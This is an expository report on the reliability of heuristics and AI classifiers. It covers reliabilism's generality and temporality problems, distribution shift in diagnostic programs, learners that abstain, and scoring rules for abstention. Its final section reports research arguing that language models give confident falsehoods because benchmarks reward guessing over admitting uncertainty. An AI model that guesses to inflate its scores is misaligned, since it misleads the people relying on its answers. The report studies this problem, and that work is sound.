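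Todd and Goodie conclude that norms of rationality have to be chosen relative to an environment. They point out that the neural network in their simulation did better than Bayes' rule in the most changeable environments and worse in others. But they used the same norm in every environment, the share of correct predictions. The simulation shows that the best strategy depends on the environment, which is compatible with using one standard for all environments.

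Whether real environments favour base-rate neglect is less certain. Todd and Goodie think base rates usually change faster than cues. Their example is measles, which is common in some years and rare in others, while red spots remain a good sign of it. But they accept that cues people invent, such as social signals, can change quickly.

Experiments by Goodie and Edmund Fantino suggest that people's expectations affect whether they use base rates. People who had to predict whether a blue or a green rectangle would appear neglected base rates when the cue was itself blue or green, but not when it was a vertical or horizontal line. With the blue and green cues, the neglect lessened over 1,600 predictions as people learned that the base rates were stable. They seem to have been able to use base rates but relied on cues that were normally trustworthy. These findings don't justify the doctors' answer,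 because the Harvard problem states the current base rate.

### Is this more than saying that strategies work where they work?

A sceptic may suspect that judging strategies separately for each environment is uninformative. If a "suitable environment" is just one in which a strategy succeeds, every strategy is by definition rational in its suitable environments.

Todd, Fiddick and Krauss answer that researchers can specify the conditions for each heuristic, often through mathematical analysis and computer simulation. The condition for take-the-best involves only the weights of the cues. An analyst can therefore estimate the weights for one group of companies, predict that take-the-best will match a weighted sum on another group with the same structure, and be wrong. Todd and Goodie also stated their predictions about base-rate neglect in advance. The results matched the predictions, but they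 were surprised by how well the neural network did in the most changeable environments.

The reply works for heuristics whose conditions for success are known, and Todd and colleagues admit that these conditions are not always easy to find. Until someone finds them, calling a heuristic ecologically rational where it has succeeded does little more than report that it succeeded. The approach also needs a limit on how finely people may divide environments, since a critic or a defender could otherwise treat a single case as its own environment.

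### Do people use heuristics in the right places?

Even a heuristic with a well-defined suitable environment is of little use if people mostly apply it elsewhere. If a heuristic is right 90% of the time in suitable environments and 40% of the time in others, and four fifths of its uses are in unsuitable environments, it is right only half the time overall.

The philosopher Mark Alfano thinks people's heuristics are in roughly this position. Alfano (2014), in *Expanding the situationist challenge to reliabilism about inference*, presents three claims that cannot all be true:

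- Most people know a lot by inference.
- Inferential knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable intellectual virtue, such as skill in weighing evidence.
- People form most of their inferential beliefs through heuristics, not through such virtues.

Alfano regards the first claim as beyond serious doubt and the third as a finding of psychology, so he gives up the second, which is a form of reliabilism. He accepts that heuristics lead to the truth in some circumstances, but holds that people overwhelmingly use them in circumstances where they do not.

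Bland replies in *Cognitive bias, situationism, and virtue reliabilism* (*Synthese*, 2018) that the evidence does not support this. In the Linda experiment, the description was written so that the stereotype and the rules of probability pointed to different answers. Without such a conflict, people have no trouble. They see at once, for example, that a man is more likely to have hair than to have blond hair. A collection of experiments like the Linda one overrepresents the cases where heuristics fail, so it is a poor measure of how often they fail in general.

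Bland also argues that people could not see or talk to each other as well as they do if their heuristics were mostly unreliable. Vision relies on assumptions, for example that objects keep their size as they move away. A listener has to guess what a speaker means from a few words and the situation, and usually guesses correctly. But Alfano doesn't count perception as inference, so the evidence from vision may not persuade him.

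For reasoning in the narrower sense, Bland relies partly on the benefits of stating problems in frequencies and partly on training. In one study, two years of graduate work in psychology improved students' use of statistical rules by about 80%, on both everyday and scientific problems. People can therefore learn to reason better, but few study psychology for two years after a first degree. Bland accepts that skill in statistics is unevenly distributed and compares it to knowledge of physics, which nobody expects everyone to have.

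Other philosophers have responded by lowering the requirement for knowledge. John Turri suggests that an ability can produce knowledge if it finds the truth more often than chance would. Alfano, in *Epistemic Situationism*, treats this proposal as an objection to his view and tries to answer it, while Bland thinks reliabilists need not concede so much. The proposed requirement is weak, since an ability that succeeded 15% of the time on a question with ten equally likely answers would meet it.

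Bland's case against Alfano's pessimism is strong, because an experiment designed to produce errors cannot show how common they are in ordinary life. But it does not establish that errors are rare. To show that, someone would have to check both the answers and the environments for a representative sample of people's everyday inferences. The result would also depend on how well people choose among their heuristics, an ability that Wallin and Gärdenfors consider more central to ecological rationality than the heuristics themselves.

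Such a sample would have to include conversations, which most experiments on bias leave out. Bland draws on work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and remember evidence that supports what one already believes. People examine their own reasons carelessly but are quite strict about other people's, so someone thinking alone may never notice the evidence against her view. In a discussion, each person can defend one side and let the others look for its weaknesses. The bias that misleads someone thinking alone can therefore help a group reach a better answer, provided that its members disagree at first and are willing to listen.

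## How close to the case at hand should reliability be measured?

Anyone who judges a strategy separately for each environment has to decide how finely to divide the environments. A hospital could count as one environment, but so could its children's ward, or a single bed on that ward on a particular night. Process reliabilists face the same difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem.

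### One belief, many types

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. Only a type of process can have a success rate, and the process in her eyes and brain belongs to many types, such as forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree by its leaves and forming a belief indoors. Because a window pane is solid, it also belongs to the type "identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction", which is unreliable because people can't see through most solid things. Until someone specifies which type counts, process reliabilism can't determine whether her belief is justified.

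Conee and Feldman require a principled rule for choosing the type. If someone picks the type only after deciding whether the belief is justified, the type doesn't explain that verdict. The rule must also give plausible verdicts, and it must not covertly introduce another theory of justification, as it would if it recognised only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence".

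A rule can choose types that are too broad. A hasty glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the yard but not to count its leaves, so a single reliability figure for hasty glances would be wrong for both beliefs. A rule can also choose types that are too narrow. If a type fits only Smith's belief on that afternoon, its reliability is 100% if there is a maple and 0% if there isn't, so calling it reliable only means that the belief is true.

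Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, adds that it can be unclear where a process begins. Suppose someone reads a thermometer, believes the reading and concludes that the thermometer was right this time. If the thermometer is good, each step is reliable. But the whole process checks the thermometer against its own reading, so it cannot detect a faulty one. The conclusion therefore comes from both a reliable short process and an unreliable long one.

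### A child's scan

Suppose a diagnostic program examines X-rays for fractures. It is right on 97% of adults' scans and 60% of children's, and adults make up 95% of its cases. Its overall reliability is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 92.15% + 3% = 95.15%.

Of 10,000 scans, 9,500 are of adults and 500 are of children. There are 285 errors among the adult scans and 200 among the children's. Children account for one scan in twenty but about two errors in five, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

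A doctor who goes by the 95% figure will trust the program's result for a six-year-old girl far too much. The 60% figure is better, but it is an average over all 500 children. Suppose the program is right for 180 of the 200 teenagers (90%) but only 120 of the 300 younger children (40%). Then even the 60% figure overstates the program's reliability for the six-year-old.

The doctor could count only six-year-olds, then only six-year-old girls, then only those with a sore left wrist. Each step makes the group more like her patient but leaves fewer records. If the program's true accuracy in a group is 60%, the typical sampling error in the observed figure is about 2 percentage points with 500 scans, 11 with 20 scans and 22 with five. If she keeps narrowing the group until only this girl is left, the program's reliability is either 0% or 100%, and she can't tell which unless she already knows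 whether the wrist is broken.

A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group with enough records to give a stable estimate of reliability. Here that is probably the 300 younger children, so she should not believe the result without examining the girl. This is sound practical advice, but it makes the answer depend on how many records the hospital keeps, whereas reliabilists hold that justification depends on how reliable a process is, whether or not anyone has measured it.

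What the doctor knows may also matter. A defeater is information that takes away a belief's justification, such as a warning that an instrument is faulty. *Defeaters and the generality problem* (2021) treats the problem posed by defeaters as only a special case of the generality problem. On this view, a doctor who knows the girl's age and still trusts the program is using a different type of process, "trusting the program about a young child", which is unreliable. If a colleague sees only the result and not the girl's age, it is less clear which type of process produced the colleague's belief.

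### Do ordinary categories settle the type?

People might agree on the type without needing a rule. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, expects this because of work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues on how people classify objects. People shown a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair, and rarely a kitchen chair or a piece of furniture. They also recognise objects fastest at this middle level, called the basic level, and children learn its names first. Rosch's explanation is that "chair" is the broadest category that still carries a lot of information. Hardly anything follows from something being furniture, but a chair has a seat and will hold a person, and "kitchen chair" adds little to that.

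Olsson thinks that "seeing" is a basic-level category for ways of forming beliefs, between "perceiving" and "seeing clearly". Martin Jönsson tested the idea in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). In two experiments, people named belief-forming processes in their own words, and their answers supported the idea that there is a basic level. In a third, judgments of how reliable these basic types are correlated very strongly with judgments of whether the resulting beliefs were justified. Olsson reports that everyone chose the same type for some of the examples. In *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes* (2015), Jönsson concludes that his results cast doubt on the usual strategy for explaining why basic levels exist.

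In correspondence with Olsson, Goldman raised an objection using the case of John, who recognises Susan across the street although a parked car hides her legs. "Seeing" is reliable, "seeing someone partly hidden" is unreliable, and "seeing someone partly hidden whose face is in view" is reliable again. Olsson's answer is to take the most specific type anyone has proposed and choose the broadest type that matches it in reliability. John's process therefore counts as seeing. If the car had hidden Susan's face, his process would have counted as seeing someone partly hidden.

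With a minimum of 80%, the rule gives sensible results for the scans. For a fifteen-year-old, the most specific type is trusting the program about a teenager, which is reliable, and the broadest reliable type is trusting the program. For the six-year-old, the most specific type is unreliable, and the broadest unreliable type is trusting the program about a child. But the verdict always comes from the most specific type on the list, and the broader type only gives it a name. The fifteen-year-old's result would have counted as unreliable if the list hadn't separated teenagers from younger children, and both results would have counted as reliable if it hadn't separated children from adults.

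Olsson admits that his account describes how people classify processes, not how they ought to. His evidence is a good reply to the objection that people have no settled idea of which type is meant. But it doesn't help the doctor, because if everyone described her as "trusting the computer", they would be agreeing on a type whose reliability figure hides the problem.

*The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) surveys other proposals. William Alston suggested that each process belongs to a natural kind, as a person belongs to the human species. Conee and Feldman reply that an act of seeing belongs to several natural kinds, since it is both a visual and an electrochemical process. Mark Heller thought that the context of a conversation determines the type, but Conee and Feldman doubt that context usually narrows the choice to one type. Others answer that rival theories of justification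 have the same problem. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (Tolly, 2016) defends this reply. If this reply is right, the problem is no reason to prefer a rival theory, but the doctor still has no reliability figure for the girl's case.

James Beebe proposed dividing a type of process by every factor that changes the chance of a true belief, and stopping when no such factor is left. Dividing this finely can make a bad method count as reliable. In an example from Jack Lyons, someone multiplies two positive whole numbers by adding them. For numbers from 1 to 10, this works for only one pair in 100 (2 and 2). For numbers from 1 to 3, it works for one pair in nine, and if the range contains only 2, it always works. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that Beebe's approach either gives no definite result or makes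 "reliable" equivalent to "true".

### Counting only similar cases

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, keeps the type broad and limits the cases that count. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can form justified beliefs by relying on the output of an AI system.
2. Hardly any such system is reliable over all the inputs it could receive.
3. A narrower type does not solve this, because a user who sees only the output does the same thing whatever the input was.
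4. So reliability must depend on only some of the cases that belong to the type.

For the second step he cites a 2019 study in which Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of vehicles. An image-recognition program identified a motor scooter in its usual position with full confidence, but labelled it a parachute in a wheelie. The program misclassified 97% of the possible poses. Later programs may handle such poses better, but most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static.

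The third step holds only for users who know nothing about the input. A doctor who knows her patient's age can trust the program for adults and ignore it for children, and these are different procedures. A critic could also doubt the first step for a user who doesn't know what kind of case the program was given. But many people do rely on outputs without knowing this, and it would be odd if none of their beliefs were justified no matter how good the system was.

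Buijsman measures reliability over inputs that are similar to the actual one and differ from it only in plausible ways. A face may be a little wider, for example, but may not have a third eye. He applies this to a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of programs that classified faces by gender. Accuracy was around 99% for white men but as low as 65.3% for the worst-served group. On his account, a user can be justified in believing the output for a white man's face and unjustified for a face from that group.

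The other limit concerns content. The range includes cases in which the program gives the same kind of output, and cases in which that output would have been correct. Suppose the 500 children's scans divide as follows:

| | Program reports a fracture | Program reports no fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Bone broken | 80 | 20 |
| Bone intact | 180 | 220 |

The program is right on 300 of the 500 scans (60%). Its reports of a fracture are right in only 80 of 260 cases (31%), while its reports of no fracture are right in 220 of 240 (92%). Whether the program reports a fracture matters more here than whether the patient is a teenager or a younger child.

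However, Buijsman's range for "no fracture" also includes the 180 intact bones that the program reported as broken, which makes the program right in 220 of 420 cases, or 52%. He includes them because a process that often misses something is a poor detector of it. That is a fair way to grade the program, but a doctor who has a report of no fracture already knows that her case is not one of the 180, so 92% is the better figure for her belief about this child.

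Buijsman adds that the success must not be accidental. On the coast, the newcomer who generalised from two red dawns was right by luck, whereas a program's success on cases like its training examples is due to its training. Buijsman leaves a full account of this difference to later work. He also gives no formula for the size of the range, though it must include more than the single case of 2 times 2.

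### Who decides what is similar?

As an example of a measure of similarity, Buijsman cites a formula by Sandra Wachter and colleagues. It adds up the differences between two cases, each divided by how much people usually differ in that respect:

distance = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / *m*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *x*<sub>*k*</sub> and *x*′<sub>*k*</sub> are the two cases' values on variable *k*, and *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the median distance of people's values from the median.

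Suppose the hospital uses age and weight, with *m* equal to 15 years and 12 kilograms. The distance between a 12-year-old girl who weighs 50 kilograms and a 7-year-old boy who weighs 24 kilograms is 5/15 + 26/12 = 2.5. Her distance from a 22-year-old woman who weighs 52 kilograms is 10/15 + 2/12, or about 0.83. By this measure, the girl is three times as close to the woman as to the boy. But the girl and the boy, unlike the woman, have growing bones, with bands of cartilage near the ends that look dark on an X-ray and can be mistaken for fractures.

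One could add a variable that is 1 for growing bones and 0 for others. Since 95% of the patients are adults, the variable's median and the median distance from it are both 0, so the formula divides by zero. Someone has to choose the variable's weight by hand, and that choice determines whether the girl's range consists mostly of children or mostly of adults. Buijsman insists that nobody may draw the range by looking at where the program succeeds. Anatomy gives an independent reason to separate growing bones from others, but there won't always be such a reason.

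Comparing images pixel by pixel avoids choosing variables but often disagrees with people's judgment. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the X-ray would look much the same to a doctor, though many of its pixels would have changed. In an extreme case, a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, the largest difference possible. Conversely, researchers have changed a program's answer by altering a single pixel.

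A program may rely on different features from the ones people notice. Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector trained on X-rays of healthy patients from one collection and Covid patients from another. The collections differed in the amount of space above the shoulders, and the detector learned to use that difference. It could therefore give different results for two patients whom a doctor considers alike, because they stood differently.

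A range based on the features the program uses might predict its errors better, but a doctor who doesn't know those features can't tell which range her patient belongs to. She needs groups that she can recognise before she relies on the result, a restriction that Bishop and Trout also place on robust strategies. The reliability figure for such a group may average over differences that affect the program's accuracy, but it does describe how often she will be right if she trusts the program.

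### Could the belief easily have been false?

Many philosophers think knowledge requires more than justified belief. Under one popular requirement, the safety condition, a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. More precisely, the belief must be true in all nearby possible worlds (situations that differ only a little from the actual one) where she holds it. If a stopped clock shows 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14, her belief about the time is true but unsafe, because she could easily have looked a minute later and been wrong.

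A good success rate does not guarantee safety, which requires that a conclusion could not easily have been wrong. If one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, someone who blames it for every bus crash will be right about 80% of the time, but in any particular crash the bus could easily have belonged to another company. Vandenburgh argues that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, so he requires safety as well as reliability.

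Vandenburgh applies the condition to distribution shift with a detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it reports Covid for every patient with either disease and for nobody else. In a hospital with 200 Covid patients and one SARS patient, a report of Covid has about a 0.5% chance of being wrong. In a second hospital, with 200 Covid patients and 50 SARS patients, the chance is 20%. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. With a threshold of 5%, SARS is a remote possibility in the first hospital but a nearby one in the second, so even the 200 correct reports there do not give knowledge.

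The same threshold shows how demanding the condition is. Of the 240 children for whom the program reports no fracture, 20 have one. A doctor who believes the report will be right 11 times out of 12, but she does not know that the bone is intact. It might still be reasonable for her to send the child home with advice to return if the pain continues, since doctors often have to act without knowing. The probability also depends on whether one counts all patients, all children or only young children, so the generality problem arises again.

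Adversarial inputs are ones that someone has altered to cause an error. Vandenburgh does not require a program to withstand every such attack, because human perception can't withstand every deception. A zookeeper could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. A program therefore needs to withstand only the attacks that are likely where people use it. If patients could alter their own scans before sending them to an insurer, the fracture program might give knowledge in the hospital but not at the insurer's office. Keeping attackers away from the scans would restore knowledge there without any change to the program.

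Vandenburgh's examples seem to use two ideas of nearness. On one, a nearby case requires only a small change to the scene, and on the other, it is likely to occur. He considers a program that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the picture. He argues that its correct report of a gull is unsafe because it would have given the same answer for a warbler in front of the same water. He counts that case as nearby even if such pictures almost never occur, but he treats an adversarial attack as remote because it is unlikely, even if it would change only one pixel. He accepts that nobody has yet turned the philosophical notion of distance into a technical one.

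### Which years count?

A strategy's reliability can also change over time, as that of weather forecasts has, so measuring it requires choosing a period. Frise (2017) calls this choice the temporality problem in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*. Choosing a type does not solve it, because the record of a single type can cover many years.

Frise considers five answers. In a made-up case that illustrates them, a program checks 1,000 scans a year for fractures over ten years. It is right on 97% of them for the first four years. Then the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and the program is right on 60% for the remaining six. The minimum for reliability is again 80%. The table shows whether the program counts as reliable under each answer at the end of year 2 and at the end of year 6.

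| Results that count | Year 2 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The running total, which must never fall below the minimum | No | No |
| The running total on one chosen date, here the end of year 10 | No (74.8%) | No (74.8%) |
| A fixed period, here years 1 to 4 | Yes (97%) | Yes (97%) |
| Everything up to now | Yes (97%) | Yes (84.7%) |
| Results near the time in question, here the same year | Yes (97%) | No (60%) |

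The first answer gives "no" even in year 2, because the running total falls below 80% in year 8. Only the last gives the verdicts most people would want.

Frise rejects all five. One of his objections is that a single belief can make too much difference. Suppose a process must be right at least 80% of the time to count as reliable, and it has been right 79 times out of 99. If the next belief is true, the rate rises to 80% and the belief is justified. If it is false, the rate falls to 79% and the belief is unjustified. The belief would be justified merely because it happened to be true.

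Another objection is that counting future beliefs makes it too easy to predict the future. Suppose most people will one day live attached to machines that feed them false experiences, so that perception produces more false beliefs than true ones over the whole of history. Someone who counts future beliefs and is sure that perception is reliable could conclude, without investigating, that this will never happen. Frise thinks counting only nearby times does not help, because perception will plausibly always justify beliefs, and the same conclusion then follows for every future period.

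That assumption has some appeal for perception but none for a diagnostic program, which nobody expects to justify beliefs forever. In *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* (2019), Jeffrey Tolly denies that Frise has found a new reason to reject reliabilism and argues that reliabilists have a principled way to choose the period over which they measure reliability.

Real programs have gone through changes like the one in the table. Buijsman describes systems that predicted demand for products accurately until the Covid pandemic, when people bought far more face masks and hand gel. Fraud detectors had treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but during the pandemic such purchases stopped being a good sign of fraud. If only results near the time in question count, these systems were reliable in 2019 and unreliable in the spring of 2020. But in the first week of the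 change, every recent record a user could have checked was still good.

Small groups of patients also have few recent records. A hospital that scans 1,000 people a year, 50 of them children, scans about four children a month. If it measures the program's accuracy on just four children from last month, the result can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

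## Is a strategy at fault if it does not signal that it has left its domain?

A hospital that scans four children a month can hardly measure how well its fracture program reads their X-rays. It would be safer if the program flagged scans unlike those it was trained on. Suppose it doesn't, and it misreads a six-year-old's wrist. Some people would fault the program for not flagging the scan, while others would say that it is a tool for finding fractures and that someone else is responsible for deciding when to use it.

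Suppose two bathroom scales are both accurate up to 150 kilograms. Under a load of 180 kilograms, one displays an error message and the other displays 150. The scales are equally good by a standard that counts only loads within their range, but the second is worse to own because its user cannot tell an overload from a load of exactly 150 kilograms.

### Strategy, selector and monitor

A selector decides which strategy to use on a case, and a monitor checks whether that strategy is still working. Either can be a person, a routine or software. In the hospital, the radiographer who decides which scans go to the program is a selector, and an automatic check that withholds results for patients under 16 is a monitor.

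The same wrong result can therefore be due to different faults. If the radiographer ignored a rule to send only adults' scans, the selection was at fault. If the age check was switched on but missed the girl, the monitoring was at fault. If nobody had built a check, whoever assembled the system is at fault, provided they could have known that children's bones would cause errors.

Where a strategy ends depends partly on how we describe it. "Report what the program finds" and "report what the program finds unless the patient is under 16" are different strategies, and the second has a monitor built in. Strategy and monitor are harder to separate in a person, because the same forecaster who reads the sky also notices, sooner or later, that her forecasts have started to fail. But psychologists' studies of how people choose between strategies suggest that this ability can fail independently of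 the strategies themselves.

### How people choose between strategies

Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, argues that people choose strategies mostly by learning from results, rather than by weighing the costs and benefits of each before they start. He cites an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which people predicted which of two shares would do better. They could buy up to six cues at a penny each, and a right answer earned 7 pence. Buying all six cues left a profit of at most a penny, whereas guessing without any earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who had worked this out would have used few cues from the start. Yet people's early choices fitted a weighted sum of the cues better than take-the-best, which stops at the first cue that separates the options, and take-the-best fitted better only later.

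The theory that Rieskamp tests, strategy selection learning, gives each strategy *i* an expectancy *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, which rises by whatever the strategy earns each time a person uses it. The probability of choosing a strategy is its share of the total:

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *q*<sub>*i*</sub> / (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Bröder and Schiffer tested what happens when the environment changes. People made two sets of 80 choices among shares. Take-the-best earned the most in some environments, and the weighted sum did in others. For half the people, the environment switched after the first set. The table gives Rieskamp's reanalysis.

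| Best strategy in the first half | Best strategy in the second half | People using the better strategy in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 77% |
| Weighted sum | Weighted sum | 70% |
| Weighted sum | Take-the-best | 65% |
| Take-the-best | Weighted sum | 27% |

The last row is the striking one because most people who had done well with take-the-best kept using it after it had stopped being the better choice, even though half of those whose environment changed had received a hint about the change. The third row is less secure because Bröder and Schiffer found no such switch to take-the-best in their own analysis, which allowed for more kinds of weighted sum. In both analyses the researchers inferred people's strategies from their choices, so some people may have been doing something else.

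The theory explains the slowness. Suppose a person has built up an expectancy of 90 for take-the-best and 10 for the weighted sum. The environment then changes so that the weighted sum earns 1 point each time she uses it and take-the-best earns nothing. At first she tries the weighted sum only once in ten rounds, so she rarely sees how well it does. The two expectancies take about 280 rounds on average to become equal. Real people changed faster than the theory predicted. Rieskamp could reproduce their speed by letting old earnings fade, but the extra complexity was justified for only 30 of the 120 participants.

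A slow selector isn't necessarily a bad one. Suppose a strategy is right 80% of the time and a person drops it after two errors in a row. In 80 rounds there will be about three such pairs of errors by chance, so she would keep abandoning a strategy that was working. A selector that doesn't react to bad luck will also take longer to react to a real failure. The forecaster could reasonably stick to her method through her first few wrong forecasts in the valley, but sticking to it after a hundred would be hard to excuse.

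### Confidence as a warning

A person might not need to wait for errors to learn that she had left her domain if her confidence dropped as soon as a case was unfamiliar. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studies how professionals such as firefighters decide under pressure, expected to disagree about how far to trust experts' intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting them. The environment must be predictable enough to have regularities, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn them. They also agreed that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign of her accuracy.

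Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of signs, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse who had worked only with adults would have misread those few signs, and her experience would have given her no reason to suspect a mistake.

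Kahneman's early work failed the first condition, or at least nobody had found a regularity that interviewers could use. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he had come to know each of them. Reports from the training school showed that his unit's predictions were almost worthless, but the feeling, which he named the illusion of validity, persisted.

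The forecaster fails only the second condition. The valley's weather may be as regular as the coast's, but she has not had time to learn it. She may feel just as sure without the skill, so she can't tell from her own confidence whether she is an expert on valleys, even if true experts do know what they don't know, as people like to say. The two conditions are more useful to somebody else, who can ask how long she has lived in the valley and how often she has learned whether her forecasts were right.

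### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines trespassers as thinkers who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, for chemistry and peace activism, and later championed high doses of vitamin C. When medical trials failed to find the promised benefits, Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science.

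Ballantyne thinks we should doubt that trespassers are reliable judges. According to a passage quoted in *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, they lack either the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. Ballantyne and Dunning point out in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf* that experts, like untrained people, sometimes claim knowledge they don't have. Unlike a beginner, an expert who does this has a good record to point to, which can mislead both listeners and the expert.

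Pauling's errors about vitamin C are not evidence against his chemistry. His mistake was choosing to rely on his own judgment where he should have deferred to people who ran clinical trials. This criticism assumes that he had left his field, and Pauling could have replied that he had not, since vitamin C is a chemical. A better criticism is that predicting what a substance does to patients requires evidence from patients, whatever field the question belongs to. Some skills are also reliable outside the field where they were learned, so a statistician can correctly identify an arithmetical error in a medical trial without a medical degree.

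### A learner that answers only where its data settle the matter

Computer scientists have built learners that can abstain from answering. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that starts with a set of hypotheses, which are candidate rules for labelling cases. It keeps every hypothesis that fits all its training examples. It then labels a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer, and otherwise abstains.

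Suppose the forecaster considers only rules of the form "it rains if the morning humidity is at least *c*", where *c* is a whole number from 1 to 100. On the coast she records three dry days, with humidities of 40, 55 and 62, and three rainy days, with humidities of 70, 78 and 90. The rules that fit these six days are those with *c* from 63 to 70.

| New morning's humidity | Rule with *c* = 63 | Rule with *c* = 70 | Output |
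|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| 66 | Rain | Dry | Abstain |
| 80 | Rain | Rain | Rain |
| 99 | Rain | Rain | Rain |

She abstains at humidities from 63 to 69 and answers everywhere else. If one of her rules is true, every answer she gives is right, because the true rule is among those that fit. No learner with the same guarantee can answer more often. At a humidity of 66, for example, two rules that fit her records disagree and either could be the true one, so any answer she gave might be wrong.

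Balcan and colleagues call a learner reliable if every answer it gives is certain to be right under the assumptions, which is much stricter than requiring a high share of right answers. They measure success after a shift by the share of new cases the learner answers, averaged over the training samples it might have received. Suppose humidity is from 63 to 69 on 7% of coastal mornings and 21% of valley mornings. With this sample, the forecaster answers on 93% of mornings on the coast and 79% in the valley, and makes no errors in either place.

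They also prove a lower limit on this share. For a large enough sample, it is at least

1 − Θε − δ.

Here δ is the chance of an unlucky sample, and ε is a small error rate that the sample is large enough to rule out. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². Θ measures how much rules that do well on the old cases can disagree on the new ones. The calculation takes all the rules that are wrong on at most a fraction *r* of the old cases, finds the share of new cases on which any of them disagree, and divides that share by *r*. Θ is the largest such ratio for any *r* above ε.

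Suppose humidity on the coast ranges from 0 to 100, with every value equally common. Rules that are wrong on at most 1% of coastal mornings have thresholds within 1 point of the true one. They can disagree only when humidity is within 1 point of the true threshold, which happens on 2% of mornings, so the ratio is 2. If no humidity is more than three times as common in the valley as on the coast, Θ is at most 6 in the valley. With ε and δ both equal to 0.01, the forecaster should answer on at least 97% of coastal mornings and 93% of valley mornings.

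The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that one of the available hypotheses is correct both in training and in use. It does not require the new cases to resemble the old ones. In the table, the forecaster answers at 99 although she never saw a morning so humid, which is safe if the true rule is a threshold and does not change. But suppose valley winds keep the rain off until humidity reaches 85. At 80, all eight of her rules then wrongly predict rain. This is concept shift, and she cannot detect it from the agreement among her rules.

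She could protect herself by considering more rules, which makes it more likely that the true rule is among them but leaves her able to settle fewer cases. If she also allows rules that predict rain only between two humidities, some that fit her records predict a dry day at a humidity of 99, so she abstains there. If she considered every possible labelling, she would have to abstain on every case she had not already seen, for the reason behind the no-free-lunch theorem.

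When no hypothesis fits every example, Balcan and colleagues suggest that the learner can require agreement among all hypotheses with a low error rate on the sample. If the forecaster tolerates one error in her six records, *c* can be anything from 56 to 78, and she abstains on values from 56 to 77. Her answers now match those of every rule with at most one error, but this no longer guarantees that they are true. The paper leaves applying the method efficiently to neural networks as an open problem.

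### Making abstention pay

Language models have no short list of candidate rules to compare, so researchers have looked at incentives instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models produce confident falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model that always guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

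They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering pays when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Both sides contain −*pt*, which cancels, leaving

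*p* > *t*.

With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, while one with a 60% chance has 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and is worse than silence. At exactly 75% the two options are equal. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay at any chance above two thirds.)

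The rule can change which system scores higher. Take the strategy from the start of this report that is right on 95% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and suppose a tenth of its cases are unfamiliar. Under ordinary grading, it scores 0.895 per case if it always answers and 0.855 if it abstains on unfamiliar cases. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it averages 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8 points on familiar cases and 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 on unfamiliar ones. It then scores 0.58 per case if it always answers and 0.72 if it abstains on unfamiliar cases.

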